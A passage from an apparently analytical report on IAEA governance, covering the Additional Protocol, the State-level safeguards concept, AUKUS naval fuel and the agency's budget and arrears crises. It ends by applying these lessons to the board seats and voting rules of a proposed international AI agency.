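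Part 2 required a new agreement with each state. The Secretariat drafted a model, and in June 1996 the governors debated it for twelve hours over two days. The United States wanted to adopt it at once, but most other governments wanted to negotiate. The Board set up a committee open to all IAEA members, known as Committee 24 because it was the 24th the Board had created. The committee met from July 1996 to April 1997, and the Board approved its text unchanged on 15 May 1997.

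States with large civilian industries worried about cost and commercial secrets. Brazil pointed out that one of its installations bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies, all of which might become subject to inspection. Germany was also reluctant until US President Bill Clinton phoned Chancellor Helmut Kohl, according to a German researcher cited by Rosenthal and colleagues.

The final text contained several concessions. States do not have to report dual-use equipment, which has both nuclear and other uses, even though Iraq's case had shown the value of tracking imports. Where a government has limited legal control over private firms, it need only make "every reasonable effort" to provide some of the information and access.

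Non-nuclear states also objected to accepting new duties while the nuclear powers accepted none. In the second volume of the history, Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) conclude that states would not have reached consensus without commitments from the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states. Of these five, the United States accepted all the measures, while Russia and China accepted only those relevant to their dealings with non-nuclear states.

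### Why the protocol is voluntary

The Board could approve a model protocol, but changing a state's existing agreement required that state's consent. No government on the committee proposed making the protocol compulsory. India and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT, had already refused to let the reforms apply to them, and a compulsory text would probably have lost the support of other governments too.

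Rosenthal and colleagues point out that some Board decisions in the 1990s suggested the agency might already have the legal authority to use the new measures. Creating a separate, voluntary protocol made that much harder to argue, at least politically, because a state that has not signed it can now say that it never agreed to the measures.

The number of countries with a protocol in force rose from 90 in March 2009 to 144 by the end of 2025. In 2009, six NPT states without nuclear weapons had more than one nuclear facility and no protocol in force: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. Mexico has since accepted one, and Iran's refusal is now part of its wider dispute with the agency.

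The objections that Brazil and Egypt raised in the 1990s help explain their resistance. Brazil thought the draft was too vague about research and wanted access limited to resolving inconsistencies in a state's declarations. Egypt wanted the protocol to apply to every state, a demand that matters in the Middle East because Israel accepts inspection of only a few sites.

The agency cannot treat the lack of a protocol as a breach, but it gives a weaker assurance about states without one. Each year it concludes only that their declared nuclear material remains in peaceful use. For states with a protocol, it can reach a "broader conclusion" that all their nuclear material is in peaceful use and that there is no sign of undeclared work.

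### The reforms of 2005 to 2007

The Board closed another gap in September 2005. States with very little nuclear material could sign a small quantities protocol, which suspended most of the inspection rules. Inspectors could therefore do little to check whether such a state still qualified. The Board changed the standard text to require these states to report their material, give early notice of any new facility and accept inspections.

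Again, the Board could change only the model protocol, so each state with an old protocol had to agree to amend it. Progress was slow, and the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (2015) recorded two such amendments in 2014.

A more ambitious attempt failed. In 2005 the Board set up an advisory committee to recommend ways to strengthen safeguards, as US President George W. Bush had proposed the year before. The committee, known as Committee 25, ended in 2007 without agreed recommendations.

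Committee 24 followed the discovery of Iraq's programme, and Committee 25 followed the exposure of secret work in Iran and Libya. Since both followed a scandal, scandal alone does not explain why only Committee 24 led to new powers for inspectors. Iraq had just lost a war and could not influence the debate in Vienna, whereas Iran had supporters there and governments disagreed about how to treat it.

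Committee 24 was also better prepared than Committee 25, which had to identify reforms as well as agree on them. Committee 24 finished quickly because the Secretariat had given it a relatively complete draft, according to *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010). By then governments had been discussing the proposals for five years and had already removed some of the most contentious ones.

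### The State-level concept

The Secretariat also changed how it used its existing powers. Under the older system, technical rules set how often and how intensively each type of facility was inspected. Two similar reactors received similar inspections, even if one was in a country with a large nuclear industry and the other was in a country with almost no other nuclear facilities. Under the State-level concept, the Secretariat looks at a country's whole nuclear programme before deciding where to concentrate its work.

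#### How it works

The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) describes how the agency plans safeguards for an individual state. Analysts first list every technically plausible way the state could obtain material for a bomb, without judging whether it wants one. They rank these paths, decide what inspectors would need to detect along each, and choose measures to detect it. An annual plan then lists the work for inspectors and for staff in Vienna, who revise it if something unexpected turns up.

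A state that has only a reactor could remove spent fuel and extract plutonium from it at a hidden plant. To look for signs of such a plant, the IAEA might take environmental samples at research institutes, study the country's scientific work and, if the state has an Additional Protocol, visit other sites.

The Secretariat considers six factors when planning this work:

1. The state's type of safeguards agreement and the agency's latest conclusion about it.
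2. Its nuclear facilities and related capabilities.
3. The quality of its own system for accounting for nuclear material.
4. Whether the agency can use methods such as unannounced inspections there.
5. How well the state cooperates.
6. The agency's past experience of inspecting it.

The effect on inspections depends on the state's legal position. If the state has no Additional Protocol or has not yet received the broader conclusion, the old rules still largely determine inspections at its declared facilities. Once it has received that conclusion, inspectors don't have to cover every path to a weapon each year. They can concentrate on material directly usable in a bomb and generally make fewer checks at declared sites, which gives the state something in return for accepting the protocol.

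#### Russia's objections

The Secretariat began using individual plans in 2001 and introduced the term "State-level concept" in its report for 2004. The Board received the Secretariat's reports, but the Carnegie Endowment found that many members were "out of the loop" while officials changed the system and its labels. Because the Secretariat treated the reform as a technical change within existing agreements, it did not need to negotiate with each state, and many governments had never properly debated the reform.

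Russia challenged the concept at the Board's June 2012 meeting. Foreign Policy Blogs (2012) describes this as a sharp reversal of Russia's earlier support for safeguards reform, though Russia also had reservations in 1995. Argentina and Brazil objected too. Iran may partly explain the timing. Seven months earlier, the Secretariat had published its annex on Iran's suspected weapons work, and some governments asked whether that investigation was a trial run for methods the Secretariat would use elsewhere.

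Grigory Berdennikov, a Russian ambassador, set out the objections in a 2014 speech, *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*. He argued that the old rules left little room for political bias because they treated all facilities of the same type alike. Judgements about a state's cooperation, or about the agency's experience there, were subjective, he said, and could be used to reward friendly governments or punish others.

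Berdennikov also warned that intelligence services could feed the agency false allegations or use its inspectors to check their own information. He wanted the Secretariat to disclose the origin of any outside information it used and defend that information openly before the Board. He argued that the Board and the General Conference had the right to set the main rules instead of leaving them to the staff.

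The complaint about the lack of debate was fair, because a system that gives officials more discretion needs more explanation than fixed rules do. The objection to subjective factors was weaker. The old rules ignored obvious differences between countries, and a state's record of answering questions is relevant to how closely inspectors should look.

The demand for full disclosure is harder to judge. In 1993 governors could examine the satellite images of North Korea for themselves, which strengthened the case against the country. But many governments would stop sharing intelligence if the agency had to reveal where it came from. The Board had avoided this question in 1992, and it came up again twenty years later.

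#### The assurances of 2014

In September 2012 the General Conference asked for a report on the concept. The report, published in August 2013, made the dispute worse. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer quoted by the Rising Powers Initiative, said it drew a "decidedly vitriolic response". Some states questioned whether the agency was allowed to look for undeclared material at all, a power the Board had supported since the early 1990s.

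The Secretariat held six technical meetings with members between January and July 2014, then published a much longer paper, the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). Its main assurances were that:

- The concept would create no new rights or obligations and would not change the interpretation of existing ones.
- States without an Additional Protocol would not have to provide the access or information it requires.
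- Political considerations would play no part in the six factors.
- Checking declared nuclear material would remain the core of safeguards.
- The Secretariat would consult each state when developing its plan and keep the Board informed.

The Board took note of the paper. That September the General Conference adopted a resolution by consensus that added a further protection by requiring a state's agreement to the practical arrangements for new measures on its territory. Berdennikov called this "a serious improvement", but still wanted a fixed list of factors and stricter rules on outside information.

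The assurances settled the immediate dispute because both sides could accept them. The Secretariat kept its method, and its critics got written limits and regular reports. The two sides did not have to agree on how far the agency could rely on intelligence.

Individual state plans are now part of the agency's normal annual cycle. Satellite images, which startled the governors in 1993, are also routine. The agency acquired more than 2,800 images in 2025 and carried out nearly 3,000 inspections and other field checks, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The members' oversight is less secure, because in September 2026 the General Conference failed to agree on its usual safeguards resolution, one of the main places where governments had written down limits on the concept.

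### Submarine fuel and the Board's agenda

The model safeguards agreement has another gap, which its drafters left deliberately. Paragraph 14 lets a non-nuclear state take material out of normal safeguards for a military use that the NPT permits, such as powering a submarine. The state must first make an arrangement with the agency, and it must still not use the material in a bomb. No state has yet put such an arrangement into effect.

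Australia would be the first if its plan succeeds. Under AUKUS, the partnership it announced with the United Kingdom and the United States in 2021, it intends to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones. In June 2026 it was still negotiating the arrangement with the Secretariat, according to the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's *Any other business (AUKUS partners’ update)* (2026).

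Since 2021, China has repeatedly requested a Board agenda item on the transfer of nuclear material under AUKUS and the safeguards that should apply to it. The item was on the agenda again in March 2026, according to the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's *Transfer of the nuclear materials in the context of AUKUS* (2026). The AUKUS partners say that the item has never had consensus support and is not a standing one. They prefer to give updates under "any other business" and let the Director General report separately.

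A majority of governors could vote to remove the item. The AUKUS partners claimed in *Nuclear safeguards AUKUS statement to the IAEA Board of Governors March 2025* (2025) that most of the Board opposed making the item permanent. Yet in *Nuclear safeguards AUKUS statement to the IAEA Board of Governors* (2024) they had said that, to save the Board's time, they were not trying to remove it. They may also have feared that a vote would make them look unwilling to discuss the subject, or encourage other governments to try to remove items on Iran or Ukraine.

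By November 2025 they were suggesting that it might soon be time to reconsider the item. The following June, Australia's Permanent Mission in Vienna accused China of trying to manipulate the agenda "solely for political purposes". InDepthNews reports that Russia and some Asia-Pacific countries also fear a loophole in the NPT, and that South Korea and Japan might follow Australia's example.

Opponents have proposed a special committee or a working group open to every member. In *Naval nuclear propulsion and IAEA safeguards*, Mayhew doubts that either would work. The problems that caused Committee 25 to fail would probably recur, and an arrangement for Australia might not suit a country in different circumstances. But other governments will probably cite Australia's terms when they seek their own, so members have good reason to discuss those terms before they set a precedent.

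The partners say the Director General will send the finished arrangement to the Board for "appropriate action". That could mean approving it or merely taking note of it, and the governors have not agreed which.

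## Paying for the agency

The Board can give inspectors new duties by a simple majority, but it needs a two-thirds majority to agree on the amount of the budget. The IAEA's money comes from three sources. All members pay compulsory shares of the regular budget. Voluntary contributions to the Technical Cooperation Fund pay for projects in developing countries. Governments also give extrabudgetary contributions, which they often restrict to a particular use.

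### How members set the budget

The Secretariat plans its work two years at a time, but members approve the budget every year. The Director General's draft goes first to the Board's Programme and Budget Committee. For the 2027 budget, governments discussed the draft informally in February 2026 and the committee met in early May. The Board then recommends an amount to the General Conference, which votes on it in September. Both bodies need a two-thirds majority, so governments mostly look for a figure that nobody will vote against.

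The General Conference also sets each member's share. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) gives the calculation for 2026. The Secretariat starts with the percentages that countries pay towards the UN's budget. It raises the largest payer, the United States, from 22 to 25 percent and leaves the 21 smallest payers at the UN minimum of 0.001 percent. It then multiplies everyone else's percentage by about 0.96 so the total comes to 100.

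China pays 20 percent of the UN budget and Japan 6.9 percent, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), which summarizes a US Congressional Research Service report. The formula therefore gives China a base rate of about 19 percent at the IAEA and Japan about 7 percent.

The IAEA calculates members' contributions to safeguards separately. For decades, under an arrangement called shielding, most members paid less than their base rate towards inspections, and a group of mainly richer members made up the difference. Only one category of members still gets a discount, and they pay 88 percent of their base rate in 2026. A member in that category with a base rate of 0.1 percent would pay about €152,000 towards safeguards instead of €172,000. On the current timetable, the discount ends in 2032.

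### What the money pays for

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025). About €6 million of this is for buildings and major equipment. The table shows how the agency divides the rest, and how much extrabudgetary money it hopes to raise for work that the regular budget does not cover.

| Programme | Regular budget 2026 (€ million) | Share | Extrabudgetary money sought (€ million) |
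|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and science | 47.7 | 11% | 22.9 |
| Health, food, water and environment | 48.5 | 11% | 23.8 |
| Safety and security | 42.8 | 10% | 61.3 |
| Verification, mainly safeguards | 171.4 | 39% | 40.2 |
| Policy, management and administration | 94.6 | 22% | 8.3 |
| Managing technical cooperation | 31.1 | 7% | 3.0 |
| Total | 436.1 | 100% | 159.4 |

The agency also wants €28.2 million in gifts for buildings and equipment, and expects €129.1 million for technical cooperation projects. If it received all of this, it would have €758.9 million for the year, about two-fifths of it from voluntary contributions.

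Salaries and benefits take up 74 percent of the operating budget, so the Secretariat cannot cut its spending quickly if money runs short. It has also set nothing aside for its retired staff's health insurance, a liability of €409 million, or nearly a full year's regular budget.

### Zero real growth

Under zero real growth, the budget rises with inflation but no faster. In The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, John Carlson and John Tilemann, a former chief of staff to Blix and ElBaradei, trace the policy to the Geneva Group, through which the main Western contributors to UN bodies have coordinated their views on spending since the 1960s. In the 1980s the group began to press for zero real growth throughout the UN system, whatever each body did. It later moved to zero nominal growth, which fixes the budget in cash terms, so inflation reduces what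 it can buy.

In 2003, IAEA members made an exception and agreed to a real budget increase, mainly for safeguards, phased in over several years. That year the General Conference also revised the timetable for ending shielding, so that poorer members would gradually pay more of the larger safeguards bill. Later increases were small. In 2023 members revised the budget upwards, but this offset only part of that period's high inflation.

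For 2026 and 2027, Grossi proposed zero real growth, with a 3.8 percent increase each year to cover rising prices. The Board recommended leaving out the increase. The regular budget therefore stays at €442.1 million in both years, instead of rising to €458.9 million and then €476.3 million. Over the two years, that is €51 million less than Grossi proposed. The Secretariat found €4.4 million in efficiency savings for those years, less than a tenth of the difference.

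#### A worked example

The verification programme receives €171.4 million in each of 2025, 2026 and 2027. If its costs rise by 3.8 percent a year, the 2027 budget will buy what €159.1 million bought in 2025, a fall of 7.2 percent. The 3.8 percent consists of a 2 percent inflation forecast and a 1.8 percent correction. Without the correction, the fall would be 3.9 percent.

The agency applies safeguards to a record amount of nuclear material and expects that amount to grow. If it grew by 2 percent a year, the agency would have 10.8 percent less money in real terms for each unit of material in 2027 than in 2025, or 7.6 percent less using the inflation forecast alone.

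Money per unit of material is a rough measure of the strain on inspectors, because spent fuel in sealed storage needs much less attention than a working enrichment plant. The State-level concept also allows fewer routine checks in some countries, but the agency cannot count on such savings to offset rising costs every year. The EU told the Board's budget committee that safeguards would probably need more money because the agency has a legal duty to carry them out.

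### The bargain over assistance

Article XIV of the Statute requires all members to share the cost of staff, meetings and safeguards, but charges and voluntary contributions are supposed to pay for the materials and equipment that the agency provides. Inspections therefore have guaranteed funding, at least on paper, while a cancer clinic or a farming project depends on what governments choose to give.

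Developing countries have accepted this on the understanding that richer members will pay for assistance. The Statute does not link the two, but each side can hold the other to the bargain. Developing countries have enough votes on the Board to block a larger safeguards budget, and richer countries can give less to the Technical Cooperation Fund.

The fund's core projects should receive about €92.1 million in 2026. The regular budget also supports the bargain by paying for the staff who manage those projects and for the agency's work on health, food and water.

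In February 2026 the Group of 77 and China called the 2026–27 budget a "significant compromise" and complained that both the regular budget and technical cooperation funding were lower than they considered necessary (G-77 2026). In May they added that a second year without a price increase would amount to another 3.8 percent cut.

A frozen budget makes the bargain harder to change. Any increase for inspectors would have to come out of another programme, and the governments that value that programme would object, so it is easiest to leave the allocations alone. In the 2026 budget, the allocations for five of the six programmes are the same as in 2025, to within a euro. The only change is a move of about €279,000 from capital spending to administration.

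### Gifts with conditions

Article XIV places voluntary contributions in a general fund, which the Board uses with the General Conference's approval. In practice, donors often choose which project their money funds. As a result, the work the agency can afford may differ from the work its members say they want.

Nuclear security, which includes protecting material from theft and sabotage, is the clearest case of the agency's reliance on voluntary funding. It gets €7.3 million from the 2026 regular budget, and the agency is seeking another €43 million from donors, about 85 percent of the total. If a donor pays for one country's border equipment but not another's, the Board has little money of its own to correct the imbalance. The EU has repeatedly said that the programme relies too heavily on such funding, although European governments are among those that agree to the regular budget each year.

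Earmarked gifts can also pay for urgent, unplanned work. By early 2025 the agency had arranged 108 deliveries of safety, security and medical equipment to Ukraine, worth more than €15.6 million. The IAEA reported that thirty states and the EU had made extrabudgetary contributions. Governments that had abstained on the Board's Ukraine resolutions did not have to pay for the equipment, which probably made the programme easier to accept. The programme still needed €22 million, which the agency had to keep asking for.

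Safeguards depend less on voluntary contributions than nuclear security does, but in 2026 the agency still wants €33.5 million in such contributions for carrying out safeguards, on top of €150.1 million from the regular budget. Paying for new laboratory equipment does not let a government decide which country inspectors visit. Still, a state under investigation can point to the donor list to question the agency's impartiality.

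### Late payment in 2025 and 2026

Members' contributions are normally due at the start of the year. The agency spends about €36 million of its operating budget each month, so if large payers are late, it soon has to draw on its reserve, the Working Capital Fund.

In November 2025 Grossi warned the Board that the agency was seriously short of cash. The EU (2025) replied that all EU member states had paid in full. Yet the agency's members still owed €124.2 million for its regular budget when it closed its 2025 accounts, according to the EU (2026), which called the increase unprecedented. The unpaid sum equalled about three and a half months' operating costs.

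The situation became more urgent in 2026, when Grossi told the June Board meeting that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). More than half the members had not paid, including some of the largest contributors. The agency was still operating that autumn, so it must have received more money or found a way to delay spending. Carlson and Tilemann wrote in The Korea Times in September that the crisis was continuing.

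They blamed the United States and China, which together owe about 45 percent of the budget and have increasingly paid late. The size of the 2025 debt, €124.2 million, fits this account. The US share is at least €110 million a year and China's is about €85 million, and few other members could leave a gap that large.

#### US policy towards the agency

The United States has withdrawn from more than 30 UN bodies but has remained a member of the IAEA and kept its Board seat. It has also delayed or stopped payments to parts of the UN system. Legis1 reported that the country owed $4.26 billion for the UN's regular budget and peacekeeping at the end of September 2026. The IAEA's difficulties therefore result partly from broader American policy, and are not necessarily a response to anything the agency did.

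Stricker wrote in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (October 2026) that two leading nonproliferation agencies faced limits on US funding. They are most likely the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The State Department had identified both as directly serving US security and economic interests.

The chemical weapons organization shows how quickly missing payments can affect inspections and disarmament. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November the organization lacked a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full. Its new head told staff that it would pause operational activities in December, and it might have to suspend the destruction of banned munitions in Syria.

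American threats have not always led to cuts. President Donald Trump's first budget, in 2017, proposed large cuts to the State Department but left US contributions to nuclear verification bodies unchanged, according to ExchangeMonitor's *No Reductions in Trump Budget to U.S. Funding for IAEA, CTBTO* (2017).

#### Why the penalty for arrears is weak

Members lose their vote once their arrears reach two years' contributions. Carlson and Tilemann think this threat has been enough to stop members from defaulting for very long, but it does little about shorter delays. The United States could owe almost €220 million, half the annual regular budget, and still vote on how the agency spends its money.

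The rule is also harder on small members in practice. A country can lose its vote over a debt of a few thousand euros that hardly affects the agency, while a large contributor can cause a crisis within months by withholding payment and face no penalty. Members that pay on time, such as Japan, South Korea and Australia, have no quick way to make the others pay.

### Discipline or control by a few

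Governments that favour tight budgets argue that a limit forces the Secretariat to drop outdated work and look for savings. Without a limit, 182 members could vote for programmes that a few of them would mostly pay for. Voluntary funding lets governments that want more of a programme pay for the extra work themselves.

This argument has some merit. The United States pays a quarter of the budget but has one vote in 182 at the General Conference, and a two-thirds majority could in principle approve spending it opposed. The 2026–27 savings also show that the Secretariat could find some efficiencies. But €4.4 million in savings is a small return for a €51 million cut, and a limit that leaves almost every programme unchanged does little to remove outdated work.

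Carlson and Tilemann argue that the policy costs more than it appears to, because some governments that insist on low regular budgets then pay separately for the programmes they value. This gives donors too much influence over the agency's priorities and makes its work look less neutral. They also call the late payments by the United States and China "bullying behaviour".

The criticism of earmarked money is most convincing when the money funds permanent duties. A donor can reasonably pay for a shipment of generators, but an agency that must inspect the same plants every year needs staff whose jobs do not depend on the next gift. Late payment is harder to defend, because it does not discipline spending that members have already agreed on, and it makes planning more difficult.

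### Has money changed a Board decision?

The 2026–27 budget is the best-documented case. The Board had an agreed method for adjusting the budget for price changes but set it aside because of members' financial constraints. The G-77 thought the resulting budget was too low but accepted it. This shows that governments unwilling to pay more can prevail over a large group that wants a bigger budget, although the budget papers do not name the governments that insisted on the freeze.

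Evidence from political disputes is less direct. Most of it comes from two General Conference disputes, over Israel's seat after 1982 and over Iran's draft resolution in 2025. Washington also lobbied in other ways in both cases, so no one can say how many governments the money influenced.

No public record shows a governor on the Board changing a safeguards vote because of a threat to withhold contributions. The United States even lost the March 2026 vote on Ukraine while the agency was short of cash, although Washington had not publicly tied US contributions to the result.

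## Designing the governing organs of an AI agency

The first calls for an international AI agency described what it should do but not who should govern it. Two recent plans set out governing organs, and both give the leading AI powers more control than the IAEA's Statute gives the leading nuclear states.

### From the 2023 calls to draft treaties

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Such an agency would inspect AI systems and require audits. A month later Guterres backed an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, adding that only member states could create one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also lists the Pope as an early supporter. Neither OpenAI nor Guterres proposed a board, a voting rule or a way to choose a head.

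According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Maas and Villalobos found in 2023 that the literature described seven kinds of institution, and the IAEA was one of the most common examples of a body that enforces rules. The paper also describes Robinson's 2025 plan for an agency convened by the UN, under which the United States and China would start talks at once so that the agency could open by 2028.

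Much of this work borrows the IAEA's functions. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) praises the IAEA for combining strict inspections with technical assistance, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats it as a precedent for binding rules backed by inspection. A designer also needs to know who would order an inspection and who could stop one.

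#### A council of two

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) answer those questions with a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Their treaty would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and require approval for runs above 10²².

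An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would set policy, adopt the budget, appoint the Director-General and approve challenge inspections, which check sites where someone suspects cheating. Both members would have to agree to any new measure, and either could veto a decision by the technical staff. Other parties could join the council's discussions by invitation, but the draft gives them no vote and no general assembly.

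With two members, each holding a veto, the council is closer to the UN Security Council than to the Board of Governors, which Scher and colleagues say it emulates. The article on the council would let the United States or China block a challenge inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by supporting each country's own intelligence gathering. It also requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve every run above the lower limit in writing, at the site, before it starts.

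#### Votes in proportion to investment

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that a group of democracies work together to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and ban rival projects. Forethought, a research organization, defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The proposal is modeled on Intelsat, an intergovernmental body founded in 1964 to own and run a global satellite network. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Forethought preferred this model to the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN because AGI would probably have mainly commercial uses.

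The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would follow shares in the project. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries that obey the rules. Newer members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies would not vote.

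Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Major ones, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. Whether this limits American power depends on who buys the shares. Suppose the 10 percent carries no votes, which the plan leaves unclear, and companies buy 12 of the 23 percent. Only 78 percent of the shares would then carry votes, and the American 52 percent would be exactly two-thirds of them.

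The plan's main text would prevent this by also requiring six of the nine founders to agree. The draft treaty in the appendix leaves out that requirement. Anyone who adopts the plan should restore it.

| | IAEA | Scher and colleagues | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits | 35 governments | United States and China at first | Countries with more than 1% of the investment |
| How they vote | One vote each | Consensus | By shares, with 52% for the United States |
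| Who can block | Half of those voting, or just over a third on some questions | Either member | The United States on everything, and others with over a third of the votes on major decisions |
| Who picks the head | Board, with the General Conference's approval | The council | No head named |
| Who pays | All members | Council members | Investors |

### The UN, the United States and China

Governments have so far created weaker bodies. The UN set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where states can discuss it. The UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a late draft of their founding resolution, limits both to non-military AI. Neither can inspect a laboratory or find a state in breach. The panel's 40 members serve as individual experts, unlike IAEA governors, who represent their governments.

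Only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel in February 2026. Five months earlier, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

China has founded its own organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Caixin Global (2026) describes as independent and outside the UN system. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. WAICO's founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). By then WAICO had 38 founding members, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson told Xinhua. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, the Russian news site Vesti reported.

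WAICO's main functions are to harmonize technical standards, make systems work together and support open-source AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by RCC, a regional communications body to which six of WAICO's founders belong. A proposal on the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog would have given WAICO a monitoring role and authority over safety standards.

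*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the official account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives WAICO's aims and headquarters but does not mention a board, votes or a head, though the agreement itself may well cover them. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, Veronika Blablová wrote that little was known about how WAICO would work or who would fund it.

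According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Guterres told the Shanghai conference that every nation needed "a seat at the table". But the two detailed plans would give most nations little or no say in major decisions.

### Choosing the "most advanced" members

A treaty can name its leading members, rank states by some measure, sell seats to investors or let all members elect the board. The IAEA's experience suggests that a vague test of who is most advanced mostly keeps the same states on the board. An old list of leading states does little harm in the nuclear field because nuclear industries grow slowly, but in AI the list could be wrong within a year or two.

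Suppose an AI agency copied the IAEA's formula but set aside six seats for the most advanced states instead of ten. Its board would also include the most advanced state from each of the IAEA's eight areas that had no state among those six.

The United States has the most computing capacity, and China is a distant second. A 2025 study of AI supercomputers by Pilz and colleagues found that about 75 percent of the computing power in its dataset was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI compared two of the largest sites and estimated that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia had about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

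China is much closer when measured by its **leading models**. The economist Alicia García Herrero wrote in the CEIAS collection that recent Chinese systems such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 can approach the quality of the best models at a fraction of Western prices. France, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates also have companies or institutes that train their own large models.

If seats were assigned by chip production, Taiwan should come first, since Scher and colleagues note that it makes most of the world's AI chips. But China would oppose a seat for Taiwan, and both detailed plans avoid the problem. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding members, and Scher and colleagues would have the agency inspect it without membership, as the IAEA does. The seats would then go to the United States, China and the four countries that Forethought lists as essential to the chip supply chain.

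| | Computing capacity | Leading models | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six most advanced | United States, China, Japan, United Kingdom, India, United Arab Emirates | United States, China, France, Canada, South Korea, United Arab Emirates | United States, China, Japan, South Korea, Netherlands, Germany |
| Added for missing areas | Brazil, Russia, South Africa, Malaysia | Brazil, Russia, South Africa, Singapore | Brazil, Russia, South Africa, Singapore, India |
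| Probably with the United States | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Probably with China | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Uncommitted | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Uncommitted votes the US side needs for a simple majority | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Uncommitted votes it needs for two-thirds | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The countries in the first two places would hold them under every test. The other places are illustrative, because no public ranking compares all countries on the same basis. The table assumes that US allies vote with the United States, that Russia votes with China and that all members take part. It counts Brazil as uncommitted, although Brazil helped to found WAICO.

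The United States and China get one seat each under every test, so the choice of test mainly affects which other states get seats. If every uncommitted member abstained, as many do at the IAEA, the American side would lead 3 to 2, 4 to 2 or 5 to 2, depending on the test. Under a two-thirds rule, 3 to 2 would fail and the other two results would pass. China should therefore prefer the computing capacity test, even though it trails badly on that measure, because that test brings in India and the Gulf instead of more American allies.

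Weighted votes would reverse this. If votes matched each country's 2025 share of computing power, the United States would have 75 percent and could pass any decision alone, even under a two-thirds rule.

Governments would also argue about which country AI capacity should count towards. An American company may run a data centre in the Gulf with American chips, and Google develops some of its AI in London. The United States would benefit from counting these by ownership, and the host countries from counting them by location.

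Any figures would also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that rate, it would grow more than sixfold during a two-year board term. An AI agency would do better to publish a formula and recalculate the results every year than to let the outgoing board judge which countries are most advanced. Governments would have to agree on the formula before they knew exactly whom it would help, which the IAEA's members never managed to do.

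### Area groups

The agency could use the IAEA's eight areas, the UN's five regional groups or no groups. It could also group states by their main role in AI, such as model developer, chip maker or user. If it uses groups, the treaty should place every member in one from the day it joins.

Geography may be a poor basis for allocating seats on an AI board. Neighbours share an interest in nuclear safety because fallout from an accident reaches them first. A dangerous AI model can spread online to any country. Two states on different continents that rely on the same foreign supplier may also have more in common with each other than with their neighbours. Blablová expects the spread of cheap Chinese models to contribute to a geopolitical divide in AI, which would cut across regions.

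Groups based on roles would fit those interests better but would be less stable. A country that opened a chip plant might change groups, and governments would fight over how to define the groups. Regional groups are probably the safer choice for elected seats, because diplomats already know how to negotiate in them and a state's region does not change.

### Majorities

The detailed plans use consensus, weighted votes and, in Forethought's main text, a majority of both votes and founders. A board could also decide by simple majority, which at the IAEA has let resolutions pass against the wishes of powerful members.

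Powerful states that lose IAEA votes rarely have to change anything at home. The United States lost the March 2026 vote on Ukraine, but the loss did not hurt its own nuclear industry. If an AI board ordered a halt to a training run in California or Beijing, it would need the government it had just outvoted to comply, and that government could refuse or leave the agency.

The agency could use different voting rules for different decisions. A simple majority of the board could demand information or declare that a state had not answered inspectors' questions. A new limit on training could require two-thirds of the board and the consent of both the United States and China, because the limit would fail if either ignored it. Either state could then veto new duties, but not questions about compliance with existing ones.

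### Finding a state in breach

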